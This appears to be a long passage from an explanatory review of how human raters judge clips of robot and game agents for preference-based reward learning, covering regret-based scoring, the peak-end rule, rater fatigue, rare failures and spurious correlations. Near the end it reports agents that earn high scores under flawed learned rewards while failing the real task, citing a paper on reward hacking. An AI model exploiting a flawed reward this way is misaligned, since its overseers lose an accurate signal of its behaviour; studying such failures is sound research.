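| Use it reliably | Obvious collisions and distance from edges or objects | None and 2 of 21 people overlooked them, and safety was one of the two top criteria | People can notice collisions in general and still miss a small one |
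| Use it inconsistently | Speed, time, path length, smoothness of speed, orientation and grasp position | Between 6 and 8 of 21 people overlooked each one | The group is too small to rank these features |
| Notice it, but disagree about what it means | Smoothness of movement | Only 2 of 21 people overlooked smoothness of path, and game judges mentioned smoothness most often | The disagreement was about human-likeness, not quality |
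| Mostly miss it | Contact force and power use | 14 and 18 of 21 people overlooked them | The videos didn't show them, so this says little about the raters' attention |

At least half of the raters noticed each visible feature that the interviews covered. However, the researchers asked about only 11 features, so raters may have overlooked others. If nobody asked whether the arm blocked a person's way to the table, for example, every rater could have missed it without the interviews showing it.

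## How do raters turn a sequence of moments into one verdict?

Two raters can notice the same things in a pair of clips and still choose differently. One may care most about a stumble in the middle, while the other cares that the robot is back on its feet at the end. The standard reward model doesn't capture this difference, because it assumes that raters add up the rewards of all the steps.

### Two ways to score a clip

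Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested this assumption against an alternative. They call the standard total the clip's *partial return*. For a clip of n steps with rewards r₁ to rₙ,

$$\text{partial return} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$$

A clip's partial return counts only what happens during the clip. Suppose one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In another, a car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

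Their alternative is *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. Let V\*(s) be the most reward the agent could still collect from situation s until the task ends. If every action has a predictable result, then

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

The first term is the most the agent could have earned from the clip's starting point. The bracket contains what it did earn, plus the most it could still earn afterward. An agent that makes no mistakes has a regret of zero. Putting regret into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

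$$P(\text{first clip preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}_2-\text{regret}_1)}}$$

Suppose an agent on a grid loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips each start 4 steps from the goal and last 2 steps. In one the agent walks toward the goal, and in the other it walks away.

| | Toward the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Best possible total from the start | −4 | −4 |
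| Best possible total from the end | −2 | −6 |
| Regret | −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 | −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4 |

The two clips have equal partial returns, so the standard formula predicts that raters will choose each clip half the time. If regret replaces partial return in the formula, it predicts that 98% of raters will choose the clip in which the agent walks toward the goal.

The two formulas agree when both clips start in the same situation and run until the task is over. Partly for this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulated comparisons of whole trajectories instead of short clips. Comparing whole trajectories makes it harder to work out which steps led to the preference.

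To judge clips by regret, a rater has to recognize good behavior. When luck plays a part, Knox and colleagues judge each action by its expected result, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending partly on how researchers ask the question.

### What people chose in a delivery game

To find out which formula describes people better, Knox and colleagues had crowdworkers compare short drives by a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost a dollar or two, depending on the road surface, and the map also had coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these rules and drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs each. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, which left 1,812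 comparisons from 50 people.

Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the drive that improved the van's prospects more between its start and its end (a correlation of at least 0.3). If people had only added up rewards, this improvement should not have affected their choices.

Regret also predicted choices better overall. The average penalty for wrong or unsure predictions was 0.57 with regret, 0.62 with partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These penalties mean that regret gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing, so neither formula predicts individual choices well.

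The small difference mattered most when data were scarce. Both formulas led to near-perfect driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret formula did so more often with 18 to 91. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return formula, which without them did worse than random driving.

These participants knew what everything in the game was worth. Someone watching an unfamiliar robot has to guess how promising its position is, so regret may describe their choices less well. Regret is also harder to use, because the software has to estimate the best possible behavior for every reward function it considers.

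Still, the results suggest that the 2017 instruction to judge only what happens in the clip goes against how people naturally judge. A rater who followed it strictly would have to prefer the car that was about to hit the wall.

### Peaks, endings and duration

People may also give some moments more weight than others. The best-known evidence comes from people who rated their own feelings about films. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students plotless films, such as a surgical amputation or penguins diving off a glacier. Each film had one version of about half a minute and another about three times as long. Students moved a slider to show how they felt from second to second, then rated their overall pleasure or discomfort.

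The researchers compared the overall ratings with the most intense moment (the *peak*), the last ten seconds (the *end*) and the film's duration. The table shows how closely each was related to the overall rating after controlling for the others named in the first column.

| Part of the experience | Pleasant films | Unpleasant films |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, accounting for the end | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| End, accounting for the peak | 0.25 | 0.04 |
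| Duration, accounting for peak and end | 0.06 | −0.02 |

Duration had almost no independent effect, and the end had one only for pleasant films. In the unpleasant films, the peak and the end were so strongly correlated (0.91) that their effects were hard to tell apart.

Fredrickson and Kahneman concluded that people seem to remember a few snapshots of an experience and average them, rather than adding up the whole experience over time. This idea is now known as the *peak-end rule*.

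An earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman is closer to rating an agent, because participants judged someone else's experience. They read a series of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. One series was 2, 5, 8 and another was 2, 5, 8, 4. The second adds five minutes of discomfort to the first, raising the total from 15 to 19, but participants judged it less unpleasant. The average of its peak and end is lower (6 compared with 8). Across all the episodes, peak and end together explained 94% of the variation in participants' judgments. However, participants read short lists of numbers, where a peak is much easier to find than in a video.

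Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found that people's overall evaluations of an experience correlated at 0.58 with its peak and end. Duration had essentially no effect. These findings support the peak-end rule, but the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did.

That last result matters for reward models because, when two clips have the same length, the one with the higher total also has the higher average. The standard formula could therefore be a reasonable approximation for such clips, even if people don't add anything up.

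The effect of endings is also less certain than the name "peak-end rule" suggests. In a 2016 paper that Alaybek and colleagues cite, Tully and Meyvis argue that people don't inherently give endings too much weight. Mah and Bernstein (2019) found little evidence for the rule when children and adults judged small, simple pleasant experiences.

The influence of a clip's last moments may also depend on whether they feel like an ending to the rater. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people talked with a new acquaintance for several hours. People's feelings during the last conversation were strongly related to their view of the whole relationship if they thought the meetings were over, but not if they expected to meet again. Software often cuts clips from the middle of a longer trajectory, so the last frame may not feel like an ending.

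### Do peaks and endings affect ratings of agents?

Experiments that test the peak-end rule on people comparing clips of an agent are hard to find. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) nevertheless warns that raters who watch videos may give more weight to later and more intense moments. To try to reduce this effect, the researchers looped their clips and set no time limit. Looping lets raters review the early part of a clip, but an intense moment, such as a violent stumble, may stand out just as much after repeated viewings.

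If the rule does apply, it could reverse some choices. Imagine two four-second clips of a robot carrying a cup, and score how badly the cup shakes in each second:

| | Shaking in each second | Total | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wobble | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 3 |
| One hard jolt | 1, 8, 1, 1 | 11 | 4.5 |

Suppose an agent carries a drink in two clips, wobbling steadily in one and moving smoothly in the other except for one hard jolt. If the jolt clip has less shaking in total, a rater who adds up the shaking will prefer it, while a rater who follows the peak-end rule will prefer the steady wobble. The second rater may have the better judgment, since a hard jolt is more likely to spill the drink. Giving a peak extra weight is a mistake only if the peak matters less to the task than that weight implies.

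Ignoring how long something lasts within a clip could affect a rater's choice, even though ignoring total duration can't when both clips are the same length. In Reacher, for example, the instructions favored an arm that stays at a medium distance from its target, so a rater who mainly remembers the arm's closest approach could choose the wrong clip.

Agent clips also differ from the experiences that psychologists usually study. *PREFAB* (2026), which presents a method for helping people label their own emotions, relies on the peak-end rule but notes that most tests of the rule use single, separate experiences. Its own recordings contain many overlapping events. A clip of a robot opening a drawer with one hand while steadying a cup with the other also contains overlapping events, and may have no single obvious peak.

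### Reward models that learn which moments count

Software can also try to infer from raters' choices which moments they gave more weight. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the plain total with

$$\text{clip score} = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

The weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average, like the one Fredrickson and Kahneman proposed for people. A neural network computes the weights from the whole clip and can give a fall a large weight and ordinary walking a small one.

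The network also bases each step's reward on everything in the clip up to that point. This helps with tasks where the past matters, such as counting rotations. After 300 comparisons, Hopper learned to do double backflips with this method but not with a standard reward model.

Kim and colleagues compared two sources of labels to see whether the method suited human raters in particular. For the first, the researchers themselves judged three-second clips. For the second, they used a *scripted rater*, a program that adds up the task's own reward over each clip, weighting every moment equally, and picks the clip with the higher total. The table shows how well agents performed after training on each kind of label, averaged over four sets of recordings per task. Higher scores are better.

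| Task | Labels | Standard reward model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Scripted | 26.3 | 50.0 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Human | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking robots | Scripted | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| Hopping and walking robots | Human | 62.4 | 83.7 |

In the maze, Preference Transformer did much better with both human and scripted labels. The scripted rater gave every step equal weight, so people's unequal weighting can't be the main reason for the improvement.

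The results for hopping and walking are better evidence that people judge differently from the standard formula, because the large improvement appeared only with human labels. But about 86% of that improvement came from one of the four sets of recordings, in which the standard model's scores also varied greatly between training runs. A third reward model, which considered the past but weighted every step equally, closed about 40% of the gap, so the weights may explain only part of the improvement.

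Kim and colleagues also inspected examples to see whether the learned weights made sense. The weight jumped when the robot turned toward the goal in a successful maze clip and when it flipped over in a failed one. These look like the moments a person would care about, but the researchers had no separate record of which moments had decided the raters' choices. In a stronger test, raters would mark the decisive moment in each clip, and researchers would compare those marks with the weights.

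Human raters and the scripted rater often disagreed. In one pair, the scripted rater chose the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal, while the human rater rejected it because the robot had flipped over. Human raters had instructions to mark down a fallen robot even if it was closer, so this example doesn't show how people judge without such instructions.

Some later researchers have adopted the idea, but it has not become standard. *PEARL* (2023), a method for training robot arms, uses the same kind of weighted sum. Neither Nayak and colleagues nor the researchers who ran the 2026 humanoid experiment used learned weights of this kind.

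*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) applies the peak-end rule to people who step in to correct a robot. One version of its method assumes that the robot's behavior gets steadily worse until the person intervenes, and another assumes that it reaches a high point first and then gets worse. The software estimates where the high point was, fits a model of how good each moment is, and uses that model to refine the estimate. The method takes the peak-end rule as a starting assumption. Also, the moment when someone loses patience with a robot may not show how they would rate a finished clip.

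### How much of the action should a clip show?

Raters can only weigh the moments they see, so the length of a clip also affects their verdict. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* reports that, in early experiments, a comparison of longer clips was more useful for training the reward model than a comparison of shorter ones, but less useful per frame.

Making clips shorter than one to two seconds didn't save raters much time, probably because they need a moment to work out what they are looking at, however short the clip is. On the robotics tasks, the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results from single frames as from clips.

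Longer clips seem to help raters partly because they provide context. In Atari games, raters often found longer clips easier to compare. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks and changes their color, the agent trained on human comparisons never learned to finish the first level. A hop onto a block looks much the same whether it completes a plan or leads into a trap, and the researchers suggest that short clips of this game may have confused the raters.

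Knox and colleagues' results suggest another reason context matters. If raters judge how much an agent has improved its position, they need to see enough to tell a good position from a bad one. A longer clip shows more of the consequences but also gives raters more moments to remember and combine.

### When raters reward progress

On most tasks in the 2017 experiments, agents trained somewhat less well on human answers than on answers from a program that knew the true reward. On the robotics tasks, human answers were between 50% and 100% as useful as the program's. On most Atari games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as 5,500 of the program's or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 of the program's.

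Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to pass other cars, was an exception. An agent that starts by acting at random hardly ever passes a car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. The program compared clips by their score, so its answers had the same problem. If the agent passed no cars in either clip, the program rated the clips equal, even if the agent had almost caught up with a car in one of them.

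Human raters tended to reward any progress toward passing a car, so the agent trained on their answers learned to close in on other cars before it was able to pass them. It ended up playing better than an agent trained with the same learning algorithm on the game's own score. Rewarding useful steps toward a goal as well as the goal itself is called *reward shaping*, and it is a plausible explanation for the better play, though the result comes from a single training run with human raters.

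Similarly, Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, learned much better from human answers than from the program's answers, apparently because the instructions asked raters to prefer clips of the robot standing upright. The true reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful than the raters' judgments. The helpful attention to posture here came from the instructions rather than the raters' own habits.

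Regret helps explain why rewarding progress can work. In the grid example, each step toward the goal has a regret of 0 and each step away has a regret of 2. If raters choose clips by regret, a standard reward model can match their choices by giving 0 points for a step toward the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent then learns from its first step whether it is going the right way.

But the reward model could match the same choices equally well by giving 2 points for a step toward the goal and 0 for a step away. Knox and colleagues show that adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the standard formula's predictions for clips of equal length, though it can change which behavior earns the most. If the task ends at the goal, an agent that starts 4 steps away and walks straight there collects 8 points, while one that steps back and forth for 100 steps collects 100. Making every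 attempt last the same number of steps, as many researchers do, removes this particular problem.

Raters can misjudge what counts as progress. A robot hand that moves steadily toward a cup seems to be getting closer to grasping it, but if the hand approaches at an angle from which it can't close its fingers around the cup, it may have to back away and start again. A rater who sees only the approach will probably reward it.

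## How do working conditions change what raters catch?

A rater may watch hundreds of clips in a day. For *Uni-RLHF* (2024), Yuan, Hao and colleagues paid about 100 people to compare clips of simulated robots, video games and self-driving cars. The workers were 18 to 45 years old and had no experience in robotics research. They judged about 60,000 pairs of clips, or around 600 each if they shared the work evenly. Each clip lasted 2 to 4 seconds.

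Researchers have published some figures on how quickly people judge clips of agent behavior and how often they agree. Evidence on how tiredness and rare events affect what people catch comes mostly from other tasks, such as looking for tumors in scans or hazards in road videos.

### Speed, agreement and instructions

The pace of the work varies widely. In the 2017 experiments, raters needed a few seconds per pair. In *ARM* (2026), five people labeled robot recordings by choosing one of three answers about the robot's progress. They labeled 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, or about one every two minutes, but only 100 when they had to mark exactly where each stage of a task began and ended.

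*OSReward* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate computers, deliberately slowed its raters down. Three computer science graduate students judged each recording independently, replaying it step by step and writing down their reasons, partly to discourage snap judgments. The labeling and checking took roughly 800 hours.

Raters agree fairly often on which robot did better. For *R2S-Eval* (2026), Wang, Ruan and colleagues had three people compare 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings. All three chose the same video for 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80% in the other, compared with 25% if they had guessed. Any two of them agreed about 86% of the time on average. But the researchers balanced the pairs across policies and outcomes, so many pairs probably showed one success and one failure. People would probably agree less often about two similar successes. Raters can also agree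 when they have all missed the same fault.

Better instructions can make raters more accurate. Yuan and colleagues tested this with clips of a self-driving car turning left at an intersection. Some workers saw only a description of the task, while others also saw five examples that experts had judged and explained. In a third condition, the researchers also discarded labels from workers who did badly on pairs with known expert answers. Each addition improved accuracy, and agreement with the experts reached 98%. However, part of that improvement comes from the filtering itself, because discarding the labels of people who disagree with experts raises agreement even if no one gets better at judging the clips.

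Some instructions required judgments that people can't make by eye. If both cars did equally well on safety and reaching the finish, raters had to choose the faster one, and could call a tie only if the average speeds differed by less than 0.2 meters per second. Trained cars averaged about 10 meters per second in this task, so the limit was about 2% of their speed, a difference too small for people to detect reliably. Unless the screen displayed the speeds, raters would have had to guess on some pairs. The instructions for walking robots also included minimizing energy use, which raters can't see in a video.

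### When failures become rare

In a typical visual search experiment, people look at a series of pictures and say whether each one contains a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Missing a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the pictures contain one.

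When targets are rare, people seem to want stronger evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found this shift, but no measurable change in people's ability to tell targets from other things. According to a leading theory, people also stop searching sooner. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in how much evidence people wanted, so the true average may be lower than the published results suggest.

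The low prevalence effect also occurs with very short videos. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analyzed an experiment in which people watched road scenes for a third of a second. Hazards appeared in either 50% or 4% of the videos. People missed a larger share of the hazards, including highly dangerous ones, when hazards were rare.

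Something similar could happen as an agent improves. Suppose it fails in half of its early clips but only 1% of its later ones, and raters miss failures at the rates from the 2005 experiment. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 clips from each stage.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with a failure | 500 | 10 |
| Share of failures that raters miss | 7% | 30% |
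| Failures missed | 35 | 3 |
| Failures caught | 465 | 7 |

Raters would miss fewer failures in total, but they would be four times as likely to miss any given failure. The reward model would also have only seven caught failures to learn from.

This is an inference from search experiments, since nobody seems to have measured how many failures clip raters miss as failures become rarer. Raters also choose between two clips instead of reporting whether a target is present. A stricter standard might lead them to dismiss a stumble as too slight to affect their choice. Software that selects pairs on which several reward models disagree, as was done in 2017, could also show raters more failures than the agent usually produces, which would weaken the effect.

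Feedback makes a larger difference. Caruso and colleagues found that people's standards shifted more when they learned after every answer whether they had been right. Clip raters usually don't get such feedback. Some who compared videos of the can-moving robot told Lyu and colleagues they wanted to know how well they were doing.

The low-prevalence effect can disappear when people get no feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports that it did in a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions. Caruso and colleagues also describe an experiment with road hazards in which the effect appeared only with feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start counting milder cases as targets when clear ones become rare.

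Once an agent stops falling over, clip raters might begin to mark down small wobbles. They might catch more faults this way, but the same wobble would then count against a clip late in training and not early on.

Experience doesn't seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Rewards reduced the effect in a laboratory experiment described in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, so pay might influence what clip raters catch. Crowdworkers who compared written answers about long videos for *PlaylistEval* (2026) earned an average of $8.23 an hour, about a dollar above the US federal minimum wage. It isn't clear whether better pay would make raters of agent clips more careful, particularly if they are paid per pair and can earn more by working faster.

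### Long sessions

People also get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

Mind wandering may partly explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones. This is hard to explain by a change in standards alone, because people whose minds wander should also become worse at telling targets from other things.

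Rating sessions can last long enough for this to matter. Some of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed found rating boring, although their sessions averaged only 15 minutes. At that pace, the 105 pairs in the second study would take about 45 minutes. But raters might stay more alert than Mackworth's participants, because they have to answer every few seconds instead of waiting a long time between events. If raters do tire, they will probably still notice a robot falling over but miss subtler faults, such as a cup tilting slightly.

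### How simulated raters make mistakes

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often test their methods on simulated raters. The simplest kind is the scripted rater, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, made such programs less perfect. Their general formula is

$$P(\text{first clip preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G_1-G_2)}}, \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

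Here rₜ is the true reward at step t of a clip with H steps. β controls how consistent the rater is. At β = 0 the program chooses at random, and at very high values it always chooses the clip with the larger G. γ controls how short-sighted the rater is. At γ = 1 every step counts equally, while at γ = 0.9 the last step counts most and the first step of a 50-step clip counts less than 1% as much.

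Lee and colleagues added one kind of error or hesitation at a time. The last column of the table compares each with what people do.

| Simulated rater | How it answers | How people may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its answers at random | They make more errors on some kinds of clips than on others |
| Stochastic | Errs more often when the true totals are close (β = 1) | They can also miss a difference that matters a lot |
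| Skip | Discards a pair if both clips have low totals | They may skip a pair because they don't understand it |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the true totals are close | They may call a tie because they missed the difference |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to later steps (γ = 0.9) | They may also remember an intense moment from the middle |

The researchers tried two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from raters that skipped pairs or called ties. On the four-legged robot task, such answers were even more useful than a perfect rater's. Both methods often did badly with raters that gave wrong answers, either at random or because the totals were close.

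Ties from people may still be harmful. The simulated rater calls a tie only when the clips are almost equally good, but a person who overlooks a collision may call a tie between a good clip and a bad one. Removing the tie option doesn't solve this. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people compared videos of simulated robot arms and had to choose one every time, so anyone who saw no difference had to guess.

These simulated raters can't overlook anything, because each one calculates its answer from the true reward. They also don't get tired or change their standards when failures become rare.

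Agents sometimes learn more from human raters than from a program that never makes a mistake. Yuan and colleagues trained agents on five Atari games using labels from either crowdworkers or a perfect simulated rater. In Breakout, where the player knocks down a wall with a ball, agents averaged 33.5 points with human labels and 3.0 with simulated ones. Human labels also led to clearly higher scores in Qbert, but scores differed little in the other three games. The researchers suggest that people notice details the game's score doesn't capture.

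### Why random errors do less harm

Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs of clips, and in 100 of them the only important difference is that one robot knocks over a bottle. If raters get 10% of answers wrong at random, they will judge about 90 of those 100 pairs correctly, so the reward model can still learn that knocking over the bottle is bad.

Now suppose the raters never notice the bottle. In these 100 pairs they prefer the faster robot, which is the one that hits it. They get all 100 wrong and the other 900 right. Their overall error rate is still 10%, but the reward model learns to give a higher score to the robot that hits the bottle.

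In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested several kinds of non-random error on three simulated walking and running robots. Some errors depended on the forces at the robot's joints, some on how similar the clips were and some on how uncertain the reward model's predictions were. When 10% of answers were wrong, agents trained with these errors scored lower than agents trained with random errors in 20 of 24 comparisons.

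That result probably overstates the difference. The learning method in these comparisons includes a filter designed to remove random errors, which reduces the harm they do. Scores also varied a lot between training runs, and the researchers averaged only five. Errors that depended on joint forces alone did more harm than random errors in some tests and less in others.

Errors tied to a feature can also be fairly harmless if they are concentrated on similar clips, because similar clips usually deserve similar rewards. When 40% of answers were wrong, the two-legged robot scored 360 with errors concentrated this way, compared with 120 with random errors.

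Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when an AI model did the judging. A small version of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can interpret images, judged an agent learning to balance a pole on a moving cart. It got 46% of its comparisons wrong, which is almost as bad as guessing, but the agent still learned the task because most of the errors involved nearly identical images. When the same share of errors was random, the agent failed completely.

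A rater's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the errors will do. A rater who often confuses two almost identical walks may be more useful than one who gets 90% of pairs right but never notices the bottle.

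## How do missed features produce spurious correlations in a reward model?

Raters who never notice the robot hitting a bottle are an extreme case. Real raters may notice some collisions and miss others, or judge by something that usually accompanies a collision. A reward model can go wrong even when raters notice everything, because it has to infer which of the many differences between two clips led to each choice.

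The table shows four routes by which a reward model can end up rewarding the wrong thing.

| Route | What the raters do | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen feature | Never notice a robot arm scraping the table | Scraping doesn't matter |
| Stand-in | Can't judge how careful a robot is, so they choose the slower one | Slowness is good, even if the robot is careless |
| Shortcut | Correctly choose the robot that picks up the larger box, which happens to be red in every pair | Red boxes are good |
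| Uneven noticing | Notice collisions mainly when something falls over | Toppling is bad, but other collisions hardly matter |

A shortcut can arise even if every label is correct. Whichever of the four routes produces the shortcut, the reward model can do well on *held-out labels*, which researchers set aside to test it. Those labels come from the same raters and the same kinds of clips, so they contain the same blind spots and coincidences.

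### A collision that raters see 30% of the time

Suppose the true value of a clip is the robot's speed minus 3 for each collision. In one clip, a fast robot (speed 2) hits something, so the clip is worth 2 − 3 = −1. In another, a slow robot (speed 1) hits nothing, so the clip is worth 1.

A rater who always sees the collision compares 1 with −1. With a difference of 2, the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88% chance of choosing the slow clip. A rater who misses the collision compares 1 with 2 and chooses the slow clip only 27% of the time. If raters see the collision 30% of the time, the overall share of answers for the slow clip is

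$$0.30 \times 0.88 + 0.70 \times 0.27 \approx 0.45$$

Now fit a reward model to those answers. Assume that other clips, without collisions, have already taught it that each unit of speed is worth 1 point, so it only has to estimate the collision penalty, p. It gives the slow clip 1 point and the fast clip 2 − p. The difference is p − 1, and the formula matches the answers when

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(p-1)}} \approx 0.45, \qquad p \approx 1+\ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.8$$

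The penalty has shrunk from 3 to about 0.8. The fast robot gains 1 point for its extra speed and loses only about 0.8 for the collision, so the reward model gives the worse clip the higher reward. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| How often raters see the collision | Answers for the slow clip | Collision penalty the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 76% | 2.1 |
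| 60% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 38% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 45% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 33% | 0.3 |
| 0% | 27% | 0 |

If raters miss even one collision in five, the penalty falls from 3 to 2.1. In the Bradley-Terry formula, only near-unanimous answers imply a large difference between clips, so a few dissenting answers lower the estimate a lot. The 2017 allowance for random answers barely changes this. With it, the penalty at 30% is still about 0.8.

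Majority voting can worsen the problem. When raters notice the collision less than about 38% of the time, most of them choose the fast clip, and a large enough panel would almost always label it the better one.

The 38% threshold applies only to this pair. If both robots moved at the same speed, raters who missed the collision would choose at random, and most labels would favor the clean clip no matter how rarely raters saw the collision. The labels are most likely to flip when a fault brings a visible advantage, such as extra speed. The best-fitting penalty also depends on the pair, so no single penalty describes raters who miss some collisions. At a rate of 30%, it would be about 0.6 for two equally fast robots, compared with 0.8 for the original pair.

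The 30% rate is made up. At least one person who watched Lyu and colleagues' robot clips missed a visible collision, but nobody seems to have measured how often raters miss one.

### When toppling gives the collision away

Raters probably don't miss collisions at random, because a bottle falling over is easier to notice than a bump that leaves everything standing. Suppose a quarter of collisions topple something, and raters notice 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. They still notice 30% of collisions overall, but they now judge the fast clip very differently depending on whether the collision topples something.

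| What happens in the fast clip | Collisions seen | Answers for the slow clip | Total penalty the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot hits something that stays upright | 10% | 33% | 0.3 |
| The robot hits something that topples | 90% | 82% | 2.5 |

If the reward model has separate inputs for collisions and toppling, the best fit assigns a penalty of 0.3 to the collision and another 2.2 to the toppling, even though the true value includes no penalty for toppling. Most of the collision penalty has moved to toppling, the condition under which raters notice the collision.

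This would matter whenever a collision didn't knock anything over, or something ended up on its side without a collision. A fast robot that bumps into a person who stays standing would score 1.7, more than the slow, careful robot. A robot whose job is to lay bottles on their sides would lose 2.2 points for each bottle, even if it never hit anything by accident.

Raters who dislike seeing things fall could give the same answers, using toppling as a stand-in for carelessness. Raters who notice collisions unevenly, by contrast, care only about the collision. The labels can distinguish these explanations only if the data include clips in which something topples without a collision. Only the raters using the stand-in would mark those clips down.

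Other conditions could change what raters notice. The closest measurements come from *discrete choice experiments*, in which people choose between options described by lists of attributes, such as price or side effects. Spinks and Mortimer (2016), in *Lost in the crowd?*, tracked the eyes of 32 people choosing between medicines with three to eight attributes. The number of attributes was the strongest predictor of how many attributes people failed to look at, and most people didn't consistently consider the same attributes from one choice to the next. Time may also matter. In *The Effect of Thinking Time on Attribute Non-Attendance in Discrete Choice Experiments*, people who worked at their own pace ignored more attributes than people whose computer imposed a 25-second delay on each choice.

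These people read lists instead of watching clips. But if crowded scenes also make raters miss more collisions, a reward model that receives camera images could learn to penalize collisions less in a crowded kitchen than in an empty hallway.

Spurious correlations can also come from who does the rating. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts who use a chatbot. They ask more specialized questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the person. The same could happen with clips if experienced raters judge most of the warehouse videos and new raters judge most of the kitchen videos. The reward model could then learn a larger collision penalty for warehouses only because experienced raters notice more collisions.

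### When raters judge by a stand-in

Raters can sensibly use a visible feature to judge a hidden one. For example, they can't see how hard a gripper squeezes a cup, but a robot that approaches slowly may well be gentler. If the slower robot is gentler in 90 of 100 pairs, raters who always choose it will be right in those 90.

The reward model can then learn their rule perfectly and still misjudge gentleness. A force sensor in the gripper would reveal the other ten cases, but a check against human labels would not. Reward models for chatbots have the same problem. According to *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, they can score long answers and an agreeable tone highly because these features correlate with people's choices.

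A feature that stands in for another is especially risky when an agent can easily produce it. Moving slowly is easier than controlling force, so training can teach an agent to move slowly without controlling its force.

### Correct labels and a bad reward

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether a reward model can fail without any human blind spots by taking the labels from a program that knew the true reward. They used three simulated tasks: Reacher, the arm task from the 2017 experiments; Feeding, in which a robot has to put a spoonful of food into a patient's mouth; and Itch Scratching, in which it has to scratch a spot on the patient's arm.

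The researchers started with an expert policy for each task and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. This gave them 324 trajectories of varying quality. The program compared every possible pair, which produced 52,326 labels. They fitted a reward model to these labels and trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward. The results are averages over three training runs.

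| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*. The learned reward predicts held-out labels well but produces poor behavior when an agent trains on it.

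These failures came from errors in the reward models rather than a weak learning algorithm, because the reward models gave the failed agents higher scores than the successful ones. In Reacher, for example, the failed agent scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the successful one scored 3.4. Under the true reward, they scored −42.7 and −5.6, respectively.

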